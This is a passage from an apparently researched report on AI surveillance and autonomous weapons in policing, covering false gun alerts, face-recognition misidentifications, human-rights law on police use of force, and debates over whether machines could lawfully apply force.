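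*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises a lawsuit the students filed in November 2026. According to the lawsuit, at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. When they found no weapon, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another told the boys, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

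No court has yet tested this account. But if the officer said that, he recognised how easily a frightening mistake could have become a shooting. A teenager who sees armed men running at him might well flee.

All four boys are Black, and Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which analyzes objects and does not use race. The position and angle of Allen's hand and the way the object reflected light triggered the alert. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white boys, which the finding does not address.

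Baltimore County had another false alarm within weeks. Staff at Parkville High School moved students while police investigated an Omnilert alert, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025).

### A misread number plate in San Francisco

The reviewers in Baltimore County did their job, but in San Francisco in 2009, police skipped the review. A patrol car's camera misread a 3 as a 7 on the plate of Denise Green's Lexus, and the resulting number belonged to a stolen truck.

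According to the federal appeals court that heard her case, *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), it was dark and the camera's photo was too blurry for the officers in the patrol car to read. They had a prisoner with them, so they radioed the number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that a vehicle with that plate was stolen. A sergeant then spotted Green's car and assumed that his colleagues had checked the plate. He did not read it himself while he was behind her, although he could have.

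Several officers pointed guns at Green, a 47-year-old woman driving alone. They made her kneel and handcuffed her before anyone compared the plates. The appeals court ruled that a jury could find the stop unlawful.

The dispatcher's confirmation probably made things worse because it sounded like an independent check. The dispatcher had confirmed only that the number belonged to a stolen vehicle. Nobody had checked whether the number was on Green's car, or even whether she was driving a truck. Plate readers have probably improved since 2009, but a better camera would not stop two officers from each assuming that the other had checked the plate.

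### Why most gun alerts are false

Gun detectors scan large numbers of people, very few of whom are carrying guns, so even a low error rate produces many false alerts.

Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, two of whom are armed. The software detects 95% of the guns and wrongly flags 0.1% of the unarmed people. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real product. On average, the software will detect about 1.9 guns and raise about 100 false alerts. Now suppose human reviewers remove 90% of the false alerts without dismissing any real ones, which is a generous assumption.

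| Illustrative stage | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 1.9 | 100 | Under 2% |
| After human review | 1.9 | 10 | About 16% |

In general, if *p* is the share of people who are armed, *d* the share of guns detected and *f* the share of unarmed people wrongly flagged, the share of alerts that are right is:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A detector can therefore correctly clear 99.9% of unarmed people even though 98% of its alerts are false. Reviewers would have to remove about 98% of the false alerts in this example for even half of the remaining alerts to be correct. Police could also use the same software where guns are more common. If one person in 950 were armed, about half of the alerts would be correct before any review. Schools are among the worst places for such a system because almost nobody there has a gun.

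In Baltimore County, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that still reached the school district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 flags required a police call.

The students' lawyers say the inspector general's figures show a false positive rate above 99%. Matthews points out that this rate is too high, because some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert about a realistic replica may be useful even if nobody needs to call the police. Still, the county's staff had to review a great many harmless images for each one that mattered.

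This record also casts doubt on the score attached to Allen's alert. The software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present, according to *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), a statement by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. That score is trustworthy only if about nine in ten alerts with the same score turn out to be guns. This is hard to believe when fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts needed the police, but a principal who sees "90%" on a phone has no way to know that.

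None of these figures shows how many guns the software misses. A student wounded in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running and failed to detect the gunman's pistol. A vendor can usually reduce false alerts by raising the threshold for an alert, but the software will then miss more guns.

### What officers do when they expect a gun

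Officers responding to a false alert often cannot easily see on arrival that there is no gun. If they could, most false alerts would do little damage. The best evidence of this difficulty comes from an experiment by Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), Taylor tested 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator. They came from 18 agencies in two states, according to Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions*.

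Each officer stood with a laser pistol in front of a screen and heard a call about a possible trespasser looking into the windows of a house. About a third of the officers heard nothing more. Taylor randomly assigned the others to hear an update, either that the man appeared to be holding a gun or that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone.

A video then showed the man facing the officer with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he pulled something out quickly and pointed it at the officer. The object was a gun for about half of the officers and a phone for the rest.

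Among the officers who saw the phone, the update made a very large difference:

| What the officers heard | Share who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| The original call only | 28% |
| The man "appeared to be holding a gun" | 62% |
| The man "appeared to be talking on a cellphone" | 6% |

The officers who saw the gun all fired, whatever they had been told. But Taylor noticed that those told to expect a phone fired much later, so wrongly telling officers to expect a phone could get one killed.

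Taylor's explanation is confirmation bias. Under time pressure, people hold on to their first understanding of an event and interpret what they see in light of it. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), he said the officers were trying to get it right and relied on the information they had. He rejected the common idea that officers simply protect themselves whenever they are unsure.

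Each percentage is based on roughly 50 officers, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap between 28% and 62% is too wide to attribute to chance. The 62% rate can't be applied to false gun alerts in general, because Taylor designed the scene to be as ambiguous as possible. Few people thrust a phone at an officer as if it were a pistol, and the boys at Kenwood put their hands up. The officers in the study also heard a message from a human dispatcher, and they might trust an AI alert more or less.

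But in a case like Kenwood, officers would not know the difference, because the software's uncertain alert had become an ordinary police call by the time they responded. They went to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which is close to the message that more than doubled the shootings in the simulator.

### When the software names the wrong person

Face recognition can also get a person's identity wrong, and officers can't check that by looking, as they can with what someone is holding. A stranger's face doesn't show them whether the name on the screen is right.

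In 2025, immigration officers in Oregon detained a woman in a raid and tried to identify her with Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app. The app belongs to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people without legal status. It returned two different names, both wrong, according to an official's testimony that 404 Media obtained and reported in *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*.

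The officers already had the woman in custody, so the face match did not cause the original use of force. The danger was how they might act on the match. ICE has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. That rule removes the human check by telling officers to disregard evidence that could expose a wrong match.

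Other software had helped bring the officers there. ICE agents testified that they had used Elite, a map-based app, during their Oregon operations, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. Testimony and court findings indicate that the two apps helped drive street arrests in communities the government had chosen for enforcement. The plaintiffs say agents arrested people without a warrant and without first making the individual legal judgments that federal law requires. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in February 2026, and the government appealed in April, according to Yoder (2026) in *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

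Just Futures Law (2026), a group that opposes the app, says people cannot refuse the scan. The group also describes a version made for local police who work with ICE. After an officer takes a photo, this version reportedly displays an instruction either to release the person or to contact ICE, without detailed information about the person, which leaves the officer very little to check. It is unclear whether any local police force uses this version.

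A false match can also lead directly to an arrest. Maryland police relied on one to obtain a warrant for a woman named Williams, who spent six months in jail, according to the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*. The ACLU says the police hid their reliance on the software from the judge, who is supposed to be an independent check on them, when they applied for the warrant. It counts Williams as the fourteenth person in the United States wrongfully arrested because of face recognition.

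#### Error rates and thresholds

Face recognition accuracy depends heavily on the threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. With a lower threshold, the software finds more of the people police are looking for but also produces more false matches, so an error rate means little without the threshold used.

In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published test results for live face recognition software that British police use to compare passers-by with a watchlist. At a threshold of 0.6 and with 10,000 people on the list, the software falsely flagged about one passer-by in 6,000, so scanning 100,000 people would produce about 17 false alerts. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts by sex or ethnicity at that threshold, but at lower thresholds the software falsely flagged Black people significantly more often.

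The laboratory's results for the other system, which became public in December 2025, were much worse. Detectives use this software to compare a suspect's photo with the images in the Police National Database. At a low threshold setting, these were the shares of searches that returned a false match when the right person was not in the database:

| Person in the photo | Searches with a false match |
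|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

An average for Black people can mislead, as the last two rows show. Black women had a false match in about one search in ten, roughly 25 times the rate for Black men. The tests grouped people by ethnicity and did not measure skin colour.

*The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs knew about the problem and ordered a higher match threshold to reduce it, then reversed the decision after police forces complained of losing leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been correct, so the complaint had some basis. But keeping those leads meant accepting more false matches, mostly of women and of Black and Asian people. The European Union's AI Act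 restricts live face recognition by police, but it does not bind British forces.

### Is a human check enough?

Omnilert says its system "functioned as intended" in the Kenwood case by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review. Education Week's *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (2025), an opinion essay that quotes the company's statement, objects that police pointing guns at a child with a snack cannot count as success.

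The company has a reasonable point, because a detector that never raised a false alarm would miss many guns. A school may sensibly prefer a sensitive detector with people reviewing its alerts. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers quickly cancelled the alert. The district blames how staff handled the cancelled alert, and the timeline largely supports this explanation.

But Omnilert supplied the alert as well as the detector, and its staff passed the image on. The inspector general found that the alert's design could lead a user to miss the cancellation, which would make the review of little use. Omnilert also advertised more than a prompt for human review. When it announced the Baltimore County contract, it wrote that the software could "verify detections" and start automated responses within seconds, including locking doors and notifying the police. Customers who read that might reasonably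 think the software had already checked the detection.

The vendors' argument holds up less well in the other cases. San Francisco's officers did not do the check, and ICE's policy is that officers should believe the app over a document that could correct it. Automation bias makes both failures more likely. A human check can stop a false alert only if someone looks at the original evidence, is allowed to disagree with the software, and can reach the officers in time.

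Baltimore County's school district retrained administrators and police in November 2025 and agreed to adopt the inspector general's recommendations. These include reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training executive staff and police twice a year. The students want a court to bar the county from using Gun Detect or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*.

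More training would help, but making a cancelled alert hard to mistake for a live one would be safer. Omnilert could stamp "cancelled" across the image and video, so anyone opening an old link would see it. Dispatchers could also ask whether a report of a gun came from a witness or from software, and pass the answer on to the officers.

Maryland has meanwhile begun a two-year study of how schools can detect weapons and report them rapidly to the police, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). Speed matters if the gun is real, but at Kenwood a faster link to the police would have left less time to catch the mistake. The principal's call there would have been harmless if the principal had waited for the safety office's answer before making it.

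Some false alerts will still get through, so how officers approach also matters. KUNM's *Low held gun can reduce police officer error, study shows* describes a similar simulation that Taylor later ran with 313 officers, who had heard that the man appeared to be holding a gun. Of the officers who pointed their weapon at him, 64% shot him when he pulled out a phone, compared with 30% of those who held the muzzle lower, at about navel height.

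## What must be true before police may use force?

Police may use force on a person only if it has a basis in national law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. The authorities must also take precautions, avoid discrimination, and report and review the force afterwards. Shooting someone generally also requires a threat of death or serious injury. These tests apply both to an officer who responds to an AI alert and to the operator of an armed drone.

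### Which texts bind and which only guide

The binding treaty rules are short, and none of them specifies when an officer may fire a rubber bullet. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 states have joined, forbids arbitrary killing in Article 6 and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment in Article 7, and protects peaceful assembly in Article 21. Regional treaties add similar duties.

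Most of the detail comes from two UN texts that are not treaties. The UN General Assembly (1979) adopted a Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials and recommended that governments use it in their own law and practice. A UN crime congress in Havana adopted the *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (United Nations, 1990), also as guidance for governments.

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, publishes general comments explaining how it interprets the treaty. Its *General comment No. 36* covers the right to life, and its *General Comment 37 on the Right of Peaceful Assembly* covers protests. These comments do not bind states either, but the Committee also decides individual complaints under the Covenant, so a government that departs from its interpretation needs a good argument.

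In practice, law and guidance overlap. Casey-Maslen (2016), in *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, argues that necessity, proportionality and precaution bind every state as general principles of law. He also notes that the European and Inter-American human rights courts cite the Basic Principles as authoritative statements of the rules. A police force that ignores the Basic Principles may therefore violate the right to life, even though its government never signed them. The argument is stronger for the core limits on force than for administrative details.

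### The seven tests

Suppose a man is smashing the windows of parked cars with a metal bar, while a police drone carrying pepper gel hovers nearby.

Police need a legal basis for using a weapon, and the law must be precise enough to limit them. The UN Human Rights Committee objects to laws that simply allow "all necessary force" to disperse a crowd. A statute alone is not enough, because a killing that national law permits can still be arbitrary under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

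The police also need a legitimate aim, such as arresting the man or stopping the damage, and punishing him is not one. Once he drops the bar and lets officers handcuff him, they must stop using force.

Whether force is necessary depends on the alternatives. Under Principle 4, officers must try non-violent means unless these have no promise of working. They could talk to the man through a loudspeaker, or keep bystanders away while he calms down. Casey-Maslen adds, more controversially, that they may have to wait for the right help to arrive, for example if the man is mentally ill.

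If the police still need force, they may use only the minimum necessary. In *Suarez de Guerrero v Colombia* (1982), police searched a house in Bogotá for a kidnapped former diplomat. When they did not find him, they waited inside and shot the people who arrived. The Human Rights Committee found a violation of the right to life, because the police gave the victims, who were only suspects, no warning and no chance to surrender.

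Police must justify even small amounts of force. In *Bouyid v Belgium* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights condemned police officers for slapping two brothers, because the brothers' conduct had not made the slaps strictly necessary. By the same reasoning, a short burst of pepper gel needs a justification.

Proportionality limits even necessary force. If the police can catch the man with the bar only by shooting him as he runs away, they have to let him go. The European Court took this position in *Nachova v Bulgaria* (2005), after military police killed two unarmed conscripts who had absconded. Officers may sometimes use more force than a suspect does, and sometimes must use much less. Casey-Maslen calls it a common misunderstanding that proportionality requires police to match a suspect's weapon.

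Precaution starts long before the police meet the man, and it gives supporters of armed drones their best legal argument. Under Principle 2, governments should give police a wide range of weapons, including ones that incapacitate without killing, as well as shields and helmets that reduce the need for any weapon. A pepper-gel drone could spare an officer from having to shoot. But Principle 3 calls for careful evaluation of such weapons to protect uninvolved people, and General Comment 36 requires strict independent testing, a standard that a company's demonstration on mannequins would not meet.

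General Comment 36 also reserves less-lethal weapons for trained law enforcement officials. The American school trials appear to conflict with this rule, because a private company's employees in Texas would release the gel. However, the Committee accepts that states may authorise private actors to use potentially lethal force. The state must then rigorously limit their powers, monitor and train them, and take responsibility for what they do. Haiti's government has the same duties for its foreign contractors.

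The ban on discrimination covers results as well as rules. The Committee considers any killing based on discrimination "in law or in fact" to be arbitrary. The words "in fact" could matter for software, because a face recognition system that produces many more false matches for Black women can direct force at them even if nobody intends it. The Committee has not said how large the difference in false matches must be to count as discrimination.

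Finally, officers must report the force they used, and someone independent must be able to review it. General Comment 37 says the report should give the reasons for the force, its effectiveness and its consequences, in enough detail to judge whether it was necessary and proportionate. If the officers were responding to an AI alert, a reviewer would need to see the alert as well. States must also investigate suspected unlawful force.

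These tests apply even in an emergency. Principle 8 rules out exceptions for political instability, although the Committee accepts that an emergency threatening the nation may affect whether a particular killing was arbitrary. Haiti's government can cite the gangs' violence as evidence of a threat, but it must still meet the tests.

### When police may shoot or kill

The 1979 Code treats firearms as "an extreme measure". Its commentary generally allows them only when a suspect offers armed resistance or otherwise endangers lives, and milder measures would not be enough.

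Principle 9 of the 1990 Basic Principles is more exact. Police may fire at a person only if less extreme means are insufficient, and only for one of these reasons:

- to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury;
- to prevent a particularly serious crime that involves a grave threat to life;
- to arrest someone who presents such a danger and resists; or
- to stop that person from escaping.

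Intentional killing has a stricter rule. Police may shoot with intent to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". An officer who fires at a man with a knife may want only to stop him, even though the shot could kill him. A marksman who aims at a hostage-taker's head intends to kill, so preventing an injury would not justify the shot.

Principle 9 refers to firearms, so it does not expressly cover a bomb on a robot. General Comment 36 does cover it, because it applies the strict rule to intentional killing "by any means" and requires an imminent threat to life. The use of explosives in Dallas and Haiti is hard to describe as an attempt merely to stop someone. The Dallas police had a serious case for killing the gunman, but it is unclear whether he was still an imminent threat while they had him cornered. If the policing rules apply in Haiti, the drone attack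 on a birthday party fails this test unless someone there was about to kill.

The Committee is also stricter about escapes. Principle 9 could allow police to shoot a dangerous fugitive who might not attack anyone for weeks, whereas General Comment 36 requires a "serious and imminent threat". The stricter rule is easier to accept now than it was in 1990, because police can use a drone to follow a fugitive who runs.

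Under Principle 10, officers must identify themselves, give a clear warning that they will shoot, and leave time for the person to obey. They may skip the warning if it would put them at undue risk, endanger others, or be clearly pointless. A remote operator can rarely cite danger to himself as a reason to skip it, although people near the suspect may still be at risk. Principle 5 requires medical aid at the earliest possible moment, so a remote operation needs people close enough to provide it.

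### When officers act on wrong information

Officers can follow all these rules as they understand the situation and still kill someone who posed no immediate threat. The leading case on this problem is *McCann and Others v United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1995.

In March 1988, the British authorities expected three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) to bomb a military ceremony in Gibraltar. They told the soldiers brought in to help with the arrests that the suspects would probably be armed and could set off a car bomb by pressing a button. Another soldier, who was not an explosives expert, looked briefly at the outside of the suspects' parked car and reported a suspected bomb, partly because the car was fairly new but had an old aerial. The soldiers following the suspects were then told as a fact that the car contained a bomb.

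The soldiers thought the suspects were reaching for a detonator and shot all three dead. None of the suspects had a weapon or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car, so nobody could have set off a bomb in Gibraltar that afternoon. The threat was real, though. Police later found the IRA's explosives in another car, in Spain.

The soldiers who fired honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot to save lives. Such a belief can justify force even when it is mistaken, so the Court did not blame them. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life.

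The majority reached this result by examining the whole operation. In the passage that Casey-Maslen quotes, the Court asked whether the authorities had planned and controlled the operation to minimise the use of lethal force. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar instead of stopping them at the border, and had made too little allowance for mistakes in the intelligence. They had also relied on soldiers trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead, which made any mistake in the briefing more likely to be fatal. The nine dissenting judges warned against judging the operation with hindsight.

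The majority's reasoning applies whether the mistake came from a human or a machine. A school district that buys gun-detection software can learn that most of its alerts are false, and so can the police. The police have to allow for this when they decide whom to send and what to tell them. At Kenwood High School, as in Gibraltar, armed people were given a doubtful observation as fact, and Taylor's simulator experiment shows how dangerous that can be.

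An officer's honest mistake therefore does not necessarily clear the state of responsibility. Having a person decide whether to fire is also a weak safeguard if that person knows only what the software reported.

The Court has not applied *McCann* to an AI alert, and its judgments do not bind American authorities. The comparison is also imperfect because a dispatcher may have only seconds to act, whereas the authorities in Gibraltar had time to prepare. But a police force has time to plan when it buys an alert system and writes the procedure for using it. General Comment 36 also requires states to plan police operations to minimise the risk to life, and cites *McCann* in support. In the Committee's view, the planning duty applies to every party to the Covenant, including the United States.

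### Stricter rules for protests

Crowds make force harder to control, because a weapon meant for one person can easily hurt others. General Comment 37 therefore starts from the duty to let a peaceful protest go ahead, even if it causes considerable disruption. Police should try to calm a tense situation and, as far as possible, direct any force at the people who are violent or threatening violence. The comment sets these limits on particular measures:

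| Measure | Limit under General Comment 37 |
|---|---|
| Dispersing a protest | Only in exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat of serious violence that targeted arrests cannot reasonably address |
| Force likely to cause more than negligible injury | Not against people who are resisting passively |
| Tear gas and water cannon | Last resort, after a spoken warning and time to leave; no tear gas in confined spaces |
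| Firearms and rubber-coated metal bullets | Only against targeted individuals, to confront an imminent threat of death or serious injury |
| Remote-controlled weapons | Great caution, with the state fully responsible |

These rules make some uses of tear gas from drones hard to defend, though they do not ban it. At Shambhu, the Haryana police would have had to warn the farmers aloud and give them a real chance to leave. A canister dropped at the back of the crowd could have blocked their way out. The Committee also warns that remote-controlled weapons may increase tension. It is harder for a farmer to argue with a drone than with an officer at a barricade.

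Several of these limits draw on *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020), a practical guide from the UN human rights office (OHCHR). For each weapon it covers, the guidance gives examples of lawful and unlawful use and describes what a person must be doing before police may use it. The guidance is not binding, but the Committee relied on it for the rules on passive resistance and rubber-coated metal bullets, and wants national laws to take it into account. Because the threshold for using a weapon depends on the person's conduct, mounting the same weapon on a drone does not lower that threshold.

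### Passages on autonomous weapons

Human rights bodies have addressed autonomous weapons directly in only a few passages, and these differ in how much they forbid.

Paragraph 65 of General Comment 36 is the broadest, because it covers peace as well as war. The Committee wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" should not be developed and put into operation "unless it has been established that their use conforms" with the right to life and other international law. This conditional rule stops short of a ban. It puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, but leaves open what would count as proof and who would judge it. Human Rights Watch doubts that any such system could meet the condition. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) goes further and calls the use of these weapons in policing inherently unlawful,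 whether they are lethal or less lethal.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, set a stricter requirement in its General Comment 3 of 2015. When police use advanced technology, it wrote, officers must remain "personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force", in a way that can protect the rights of each individual. In discussing armed conflict, the Commission also called for meaningful human control over machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force.

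The Commission's policing rule almost entirely rules out a border gun that fires at a heat signature while the guard is elsewhere. The rule covers pepper gel as well as bullets because it refers to force in general. The Charter binds almost every African state, but the comment, which is the Commission's interpretation of the Charter, is not binding by itself.

General Comment 37 bans police from using fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention after deployment, but the ban covers only protests. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's record of the debate, one member wanted "shall never be used" instead of "should never be used", and the Committee adopted the stronger wording. Christof Heyns, the South African lawyer responsible for the draft, raised the problem of who would answer for a robot's mistake.

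The ban is narrower than the Committee's discussion suggested. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019) reported that the experts wanted to prohibit autonomous systems that deliver "lethal or less-lethal force", but the paragraph in General Comment 37 mentions only lethal force. An autonomous drone that pepper-sprayed protesters would therefore fall outside its express wording, unless the spray could kill. The police would still have to meet the ordinary tests, including having someone accountable for each use of force.

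In 2024 the UN published a model protocol on policing protests, with a companion toolkit on digital technology. Police forces may adopt the practical advice in both, but neither creates a new legal duty. They are likely to matter most for cameras, unarmed drones and face recognition, which police already use at protests. Human rights checks before police deploy such tools can prevent a bad alert from reaching an armed officer.

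The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014) suggested that the Council set out a basic legal framework for armed drones and stay involved with autonomous weapons. A 2016 report by the Special Rapporteur, excerpted by PULP, the University of Pretoria's law press, warned of "a clear protection gap" if the Council did not deal with these weapons in domestic policing, because other UN bodies do not play the same role there.

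When Brehm reviewed the law in 2017, no rule of international law specifically restricted autonomy in weapons. The Committee's two general comments have since clarified how it reads the Covenant, but they are not new treaty rules. The Covenant does not specifically forbid autonomous pepper-gel drones, so a government that wanted them for ordinary patrols would have to defend them under the general tests for police force.

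## Could a machine meet the legal tests for using force?

Before anyone uses force on a person, the law requires somebody to judge whether that person is about to attack, whether something milder would work, and how much harm the danger justifies. A machine may soon recognise a knife or a raised hand more reliably than a frightened officer can, but that is not enough to meet these tests. Police who wanted to leave the judgments to a machine would have to prove that it can make them, and they are a long way from doing so.

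Christof Heyns, the lawyer who drafted the Human Rights Committee's rules on protests, thought that proof of competence would not be enough. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he asked two questions about these weapons: "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" Better technology could change the answer to the first question, but the second would remain open because a person may object even to a machine that never makes a mistake.

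Heyns was writing about war, but the distinction fits policing too. He judged whether a machine could do the job by comparing it with people, who also make many mistakes. He imagined a test in which experts try to tell the results of human targeting from those of machine targeting. He would still have examined a machine more closely than he would the average soldier.

Heyns set a stricter standard for policing in a 2014 talk to government experts in Geneva, reprinted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*. If autonomous force infringes someone's rights, he said, the state must show why it did not use a human being, or perhaps a remote-controlled system, instead. A machine would therefore have to do better than both a panicking officer and a calm operator watching through the same camera.

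### Objections that better technology might answer

Heyns and Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, set out most of the practical objections between 2013 and 2017, and Human Rights Watch restated many of them in 2025. AI has changed a great deal since the earlier work. Current models can describe what is happening in a video and hold a spoken conversation, so any claim that a machine cannot do something needs recent evidence.

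#### Reading intent

Police officers may usually shoot only when a threat is seconds away, so the decision depends heavily on what the person intends to do. Heyns found it very difficult to conceive of a machine that could establish an intention to attack with enough certainty to justify deadly force. Human Rights Watch adds that software may misread a tone of voice or a facial expression, whereas officers can relate to a suspect as a fellow human being. Someone facing an armed robot might also not know how to act, and the robot could misread the fear it causes as aggression.

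Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, calls the task of designing such encounters the "deadly design problem". The title is a slogan from American protests against police shootings. Asaro accepts that a robot might learn to recognise raised hands, but thinks the legal guidelines on force would be much harder to build in. He asks robot designers to adopt a moratorium on machines that use violence against people.

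This objection is about error rates, which can improve. A system without emotions may still be able to predict the emotions of others, though Human Rights Watch suggests otherwise. Software can predict that a borrower will default without ever having been in debt. Officers are not very reliable either. In Taylor's simulator, 28% of those who had heard only the original call shot a man holding a phone.

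Training the software would still be difficult because developers would need recordings of many encounters, labelled with what each person was about to do. Once police have shot someone, nobody can know for certain what that person would have done.

#### Judging how much force is enough

An officer choosing a proportionate response may have to consider a suspect's mental state, history and demands. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could do this in circumstances its designers had not foreseen. Ali and Ramamurthy (2025), in *Humanity at the Crossroads*, argue that nobody could code in advance for the endless scenarios that police work produces.

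That is a good argument against a program that follows a written list of rules. It is weaker against AI trained on examples, which can respond to a situation that nobody listed. But the police would have trouble predicting the response, and they need to know that a weapon will stay within the law before they deploy it.

Some of the difficulty would remain even if the software's predictions were perfect. Suppose it correctly calculated that pepper gel had a 2% chance of seriously injuring a man and a 90% chance of stopping him from smashing a car window. Somebody would still have to decide whether protecting the window justified the risk of injuring him.

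#### Talking someone down

Human Rights Watch wrote in 2025 that there was little prospect "at present" of an autonomous weapon that could defuse a standoff as a human could. This already looks too pessimistic about conversation, because AI can hold a calm, patient conversation for hours, in many languages.

A desperate man might not listen to a machine. Negotiators often make promises, for example that nobody will hurt him if he comes out. A machine can say the same words, but he has reason to believe them only if the officers outside will honour them. A robot with a loudspeaker could avoid this problem by relaying a human negotiator's voice.

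#### Telling peaceful protesters from violent ones

Peaceful protesters may push and shove, cover their faces, or carry gas masks and mock weapons to make a point. They may also be defending themselves against violent counter-protesters. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine would struggle to tell who started a fight and could not understand a protest's history and atmosphere.

Software that combined several camera angles might eventually be able to work out who threw a bottle when an officer in the police line saw only the bottle land. It would still have to distinguish one person's violence from the conduct of everyone nearby, as the Inter-American Court of Human Rights requires.

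Greater accuracy would not remove the fear of such weapons, and might increase it. Asaro, quoted by Human Rights Watch, warns that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power even if they rarely carried it out. A government that could reliably pick out each protester would frighten more people than one whose machines often failed.

#### Acting on learned bias

Human Rights Watch cites research on three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photo. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were above 20% in one program and above 34% in the other two. Those programs are now old, so the British police's face recognition results are better evidence that the problem persists.

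Developers can measure this kind of bias before deployment and reduce it, which is harder to do with an officer's prejudices. Human Rights Watch replies that a human operator may notice a biased result and override it. People can do this, but the cases of misread plates and wrong face matches show that they often do not.

A robot with no bias in individual encounters could still take part in discriminatory policing. Asaro's *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?* describes how this might happen. Police use past records to decide where to send the robots, which leads them to poor and minority neighbourhoods. The robots have more encounters and make more arrests there, and those arrests then seem to justify sending more robots. To break this cycle, the police would have to change where they send the robots, because improving the sensors would not break it.

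Treating everyone the same can also be wrong. Asaro points to people who need special consideration, including those who are deaf, mentally ill or having a medical emergency. A deaf man may fail to obey a spoken order because he cannot hear it, rather than out of defiance.

### Would killing by machine violate human dignity?

The main objection that no improvement in accuracy could answer is that nobody should die through a process unable to grasp what a life is. Human Rights Watch says explicitly that this concern would remain even if the weapons made no errors. Its argument and Heyns's can be put as follows:

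1. Anyone who deliberately kills a person must first take account of the worth of that person's life.
2. Only someone who can grasp what a life is can take account of its worth.
3. An autonomous weapon cannot grasp what a life is.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects and kills someone, no human being has considered whether that particular person must die.
5. Therefore the killing violates the person's dignity, even if an officer could lawfully have fired the same shot.

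Heyns argues that writing a weapon's software and switching it on does not amount to adequate human consideration of each use of force. He compares it to the mandatory death penalty. Human rights bodies object to laws that impose death on everyone who meets certain criteria, because a judge must be free to consider the individual case. A programmer, much like the legislature, decides about people they have never seen. This argument is especially strong in policing, where the law requires a justification for force against each person.

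The claim that machines cannot grasp what a life is may not always be true. Heyns says that they lack "morality and mortality" by their nature. If a future AI did understand death, the argument would need another basis. But police would need a way to check this, and a machine's talking movingly about the value of life would not show that it understood what a life is.

#### The bullet fired in panic

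The most awkward objection to the dignity argument is that an officer who panics and shoots a man holding a phone has not weighed the worth of the man's life either. If dignity requires someone to actually weigh it, the panicked shot violates dignity just as the machine's does. Requiring only that the shooter was capable of weighing it would avoid this result, but would do very little for the man who was shot.

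Heyns's work suggests a reply. When a person holds the gun, a killing faces two barriers, because the law must allow it and the person must also find it warranted. People sometimes hold back from a lawful shot because it seems wrong. The panicking officer failed to make that second judgment, but an autonomous weapon removes it from every encounter.

This is a good reason to keep a capable person in the decision, though it does not show that an officer who shoots in panic respects the person shot. It also depends partly on how often officers panic compared with how often they show mercy. If panic were far more common, removing officers could save many lives, and the loss of the second barrier would be harder to defend.

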